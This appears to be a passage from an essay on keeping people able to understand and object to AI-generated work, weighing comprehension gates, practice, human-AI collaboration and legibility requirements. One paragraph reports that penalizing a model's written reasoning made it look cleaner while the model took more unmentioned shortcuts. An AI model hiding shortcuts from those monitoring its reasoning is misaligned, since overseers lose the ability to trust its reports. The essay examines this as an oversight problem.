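The simplest proposal is to make people understand each change before they accept it. Practitioners in the same review recommend keeping changes small enough to review, writing down the reasons for decisions, and using "comprehension gates", which block a change until someone understands it. For Bun, reading every added line during the 11 days would have taken about 38 people working eight hours a day. At $100 an hour, that would have cost about $340,000, roughly twice the $165,000 or so spent on the AI.

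Reading the most important 5% would take only about 170 hours, which seems a better use of people's time. But someone has to know how to identify that 5%, and a busy reviewer could pass a comprehension check by asking an AI what to say.

People could also do some of the work themselves to keep in practice, as airline pilots do in simulators. But the work would take longer. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants finished their tasks significantly faster with the chatbot.

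In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that developers could build more AI that works with people instead of replacing them. This would keep people involved in the work, which is probably the best way for them to keep understanding it. But keeping them involved may sacrifice more performance as models improve. Carter recalls that in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By the time of AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing. Chess has a fixed goal, though, and people may have more to contribute where part of the job is deciding what to aim for.

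Carter proposes building places to store AI findings, systems that specialise in explaining them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He doesn't want to slow AI down. These tools would use AI to interpret discoveries, so they would need the same checks for invented details as AI interpreters of activations. They would also produce even more text for people to read.

Horvitz and West think that AI systems that help build other systems should produce explanations people can examine, and that researchers should encourage AIs to communicate in ways people can follow. But developers might train models to produce text that only looks understandable. In Google's accidental experiment, penalizing a model's written reasoning made the reasoning look better, while the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

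Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people. This rule would do the most to preserve people's ability to object, but it could also require the largest sacrifices. If the sceptics are right, it would mean giving up some of the best laws and discoveries because nobody could explain them. Even if the optimists are right, people would have to spend time on explanations that their competitors skip. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI have downsides and give people reasons to get around them, so a country that adopted the rule when others had not would be under constant pressure to drop it.
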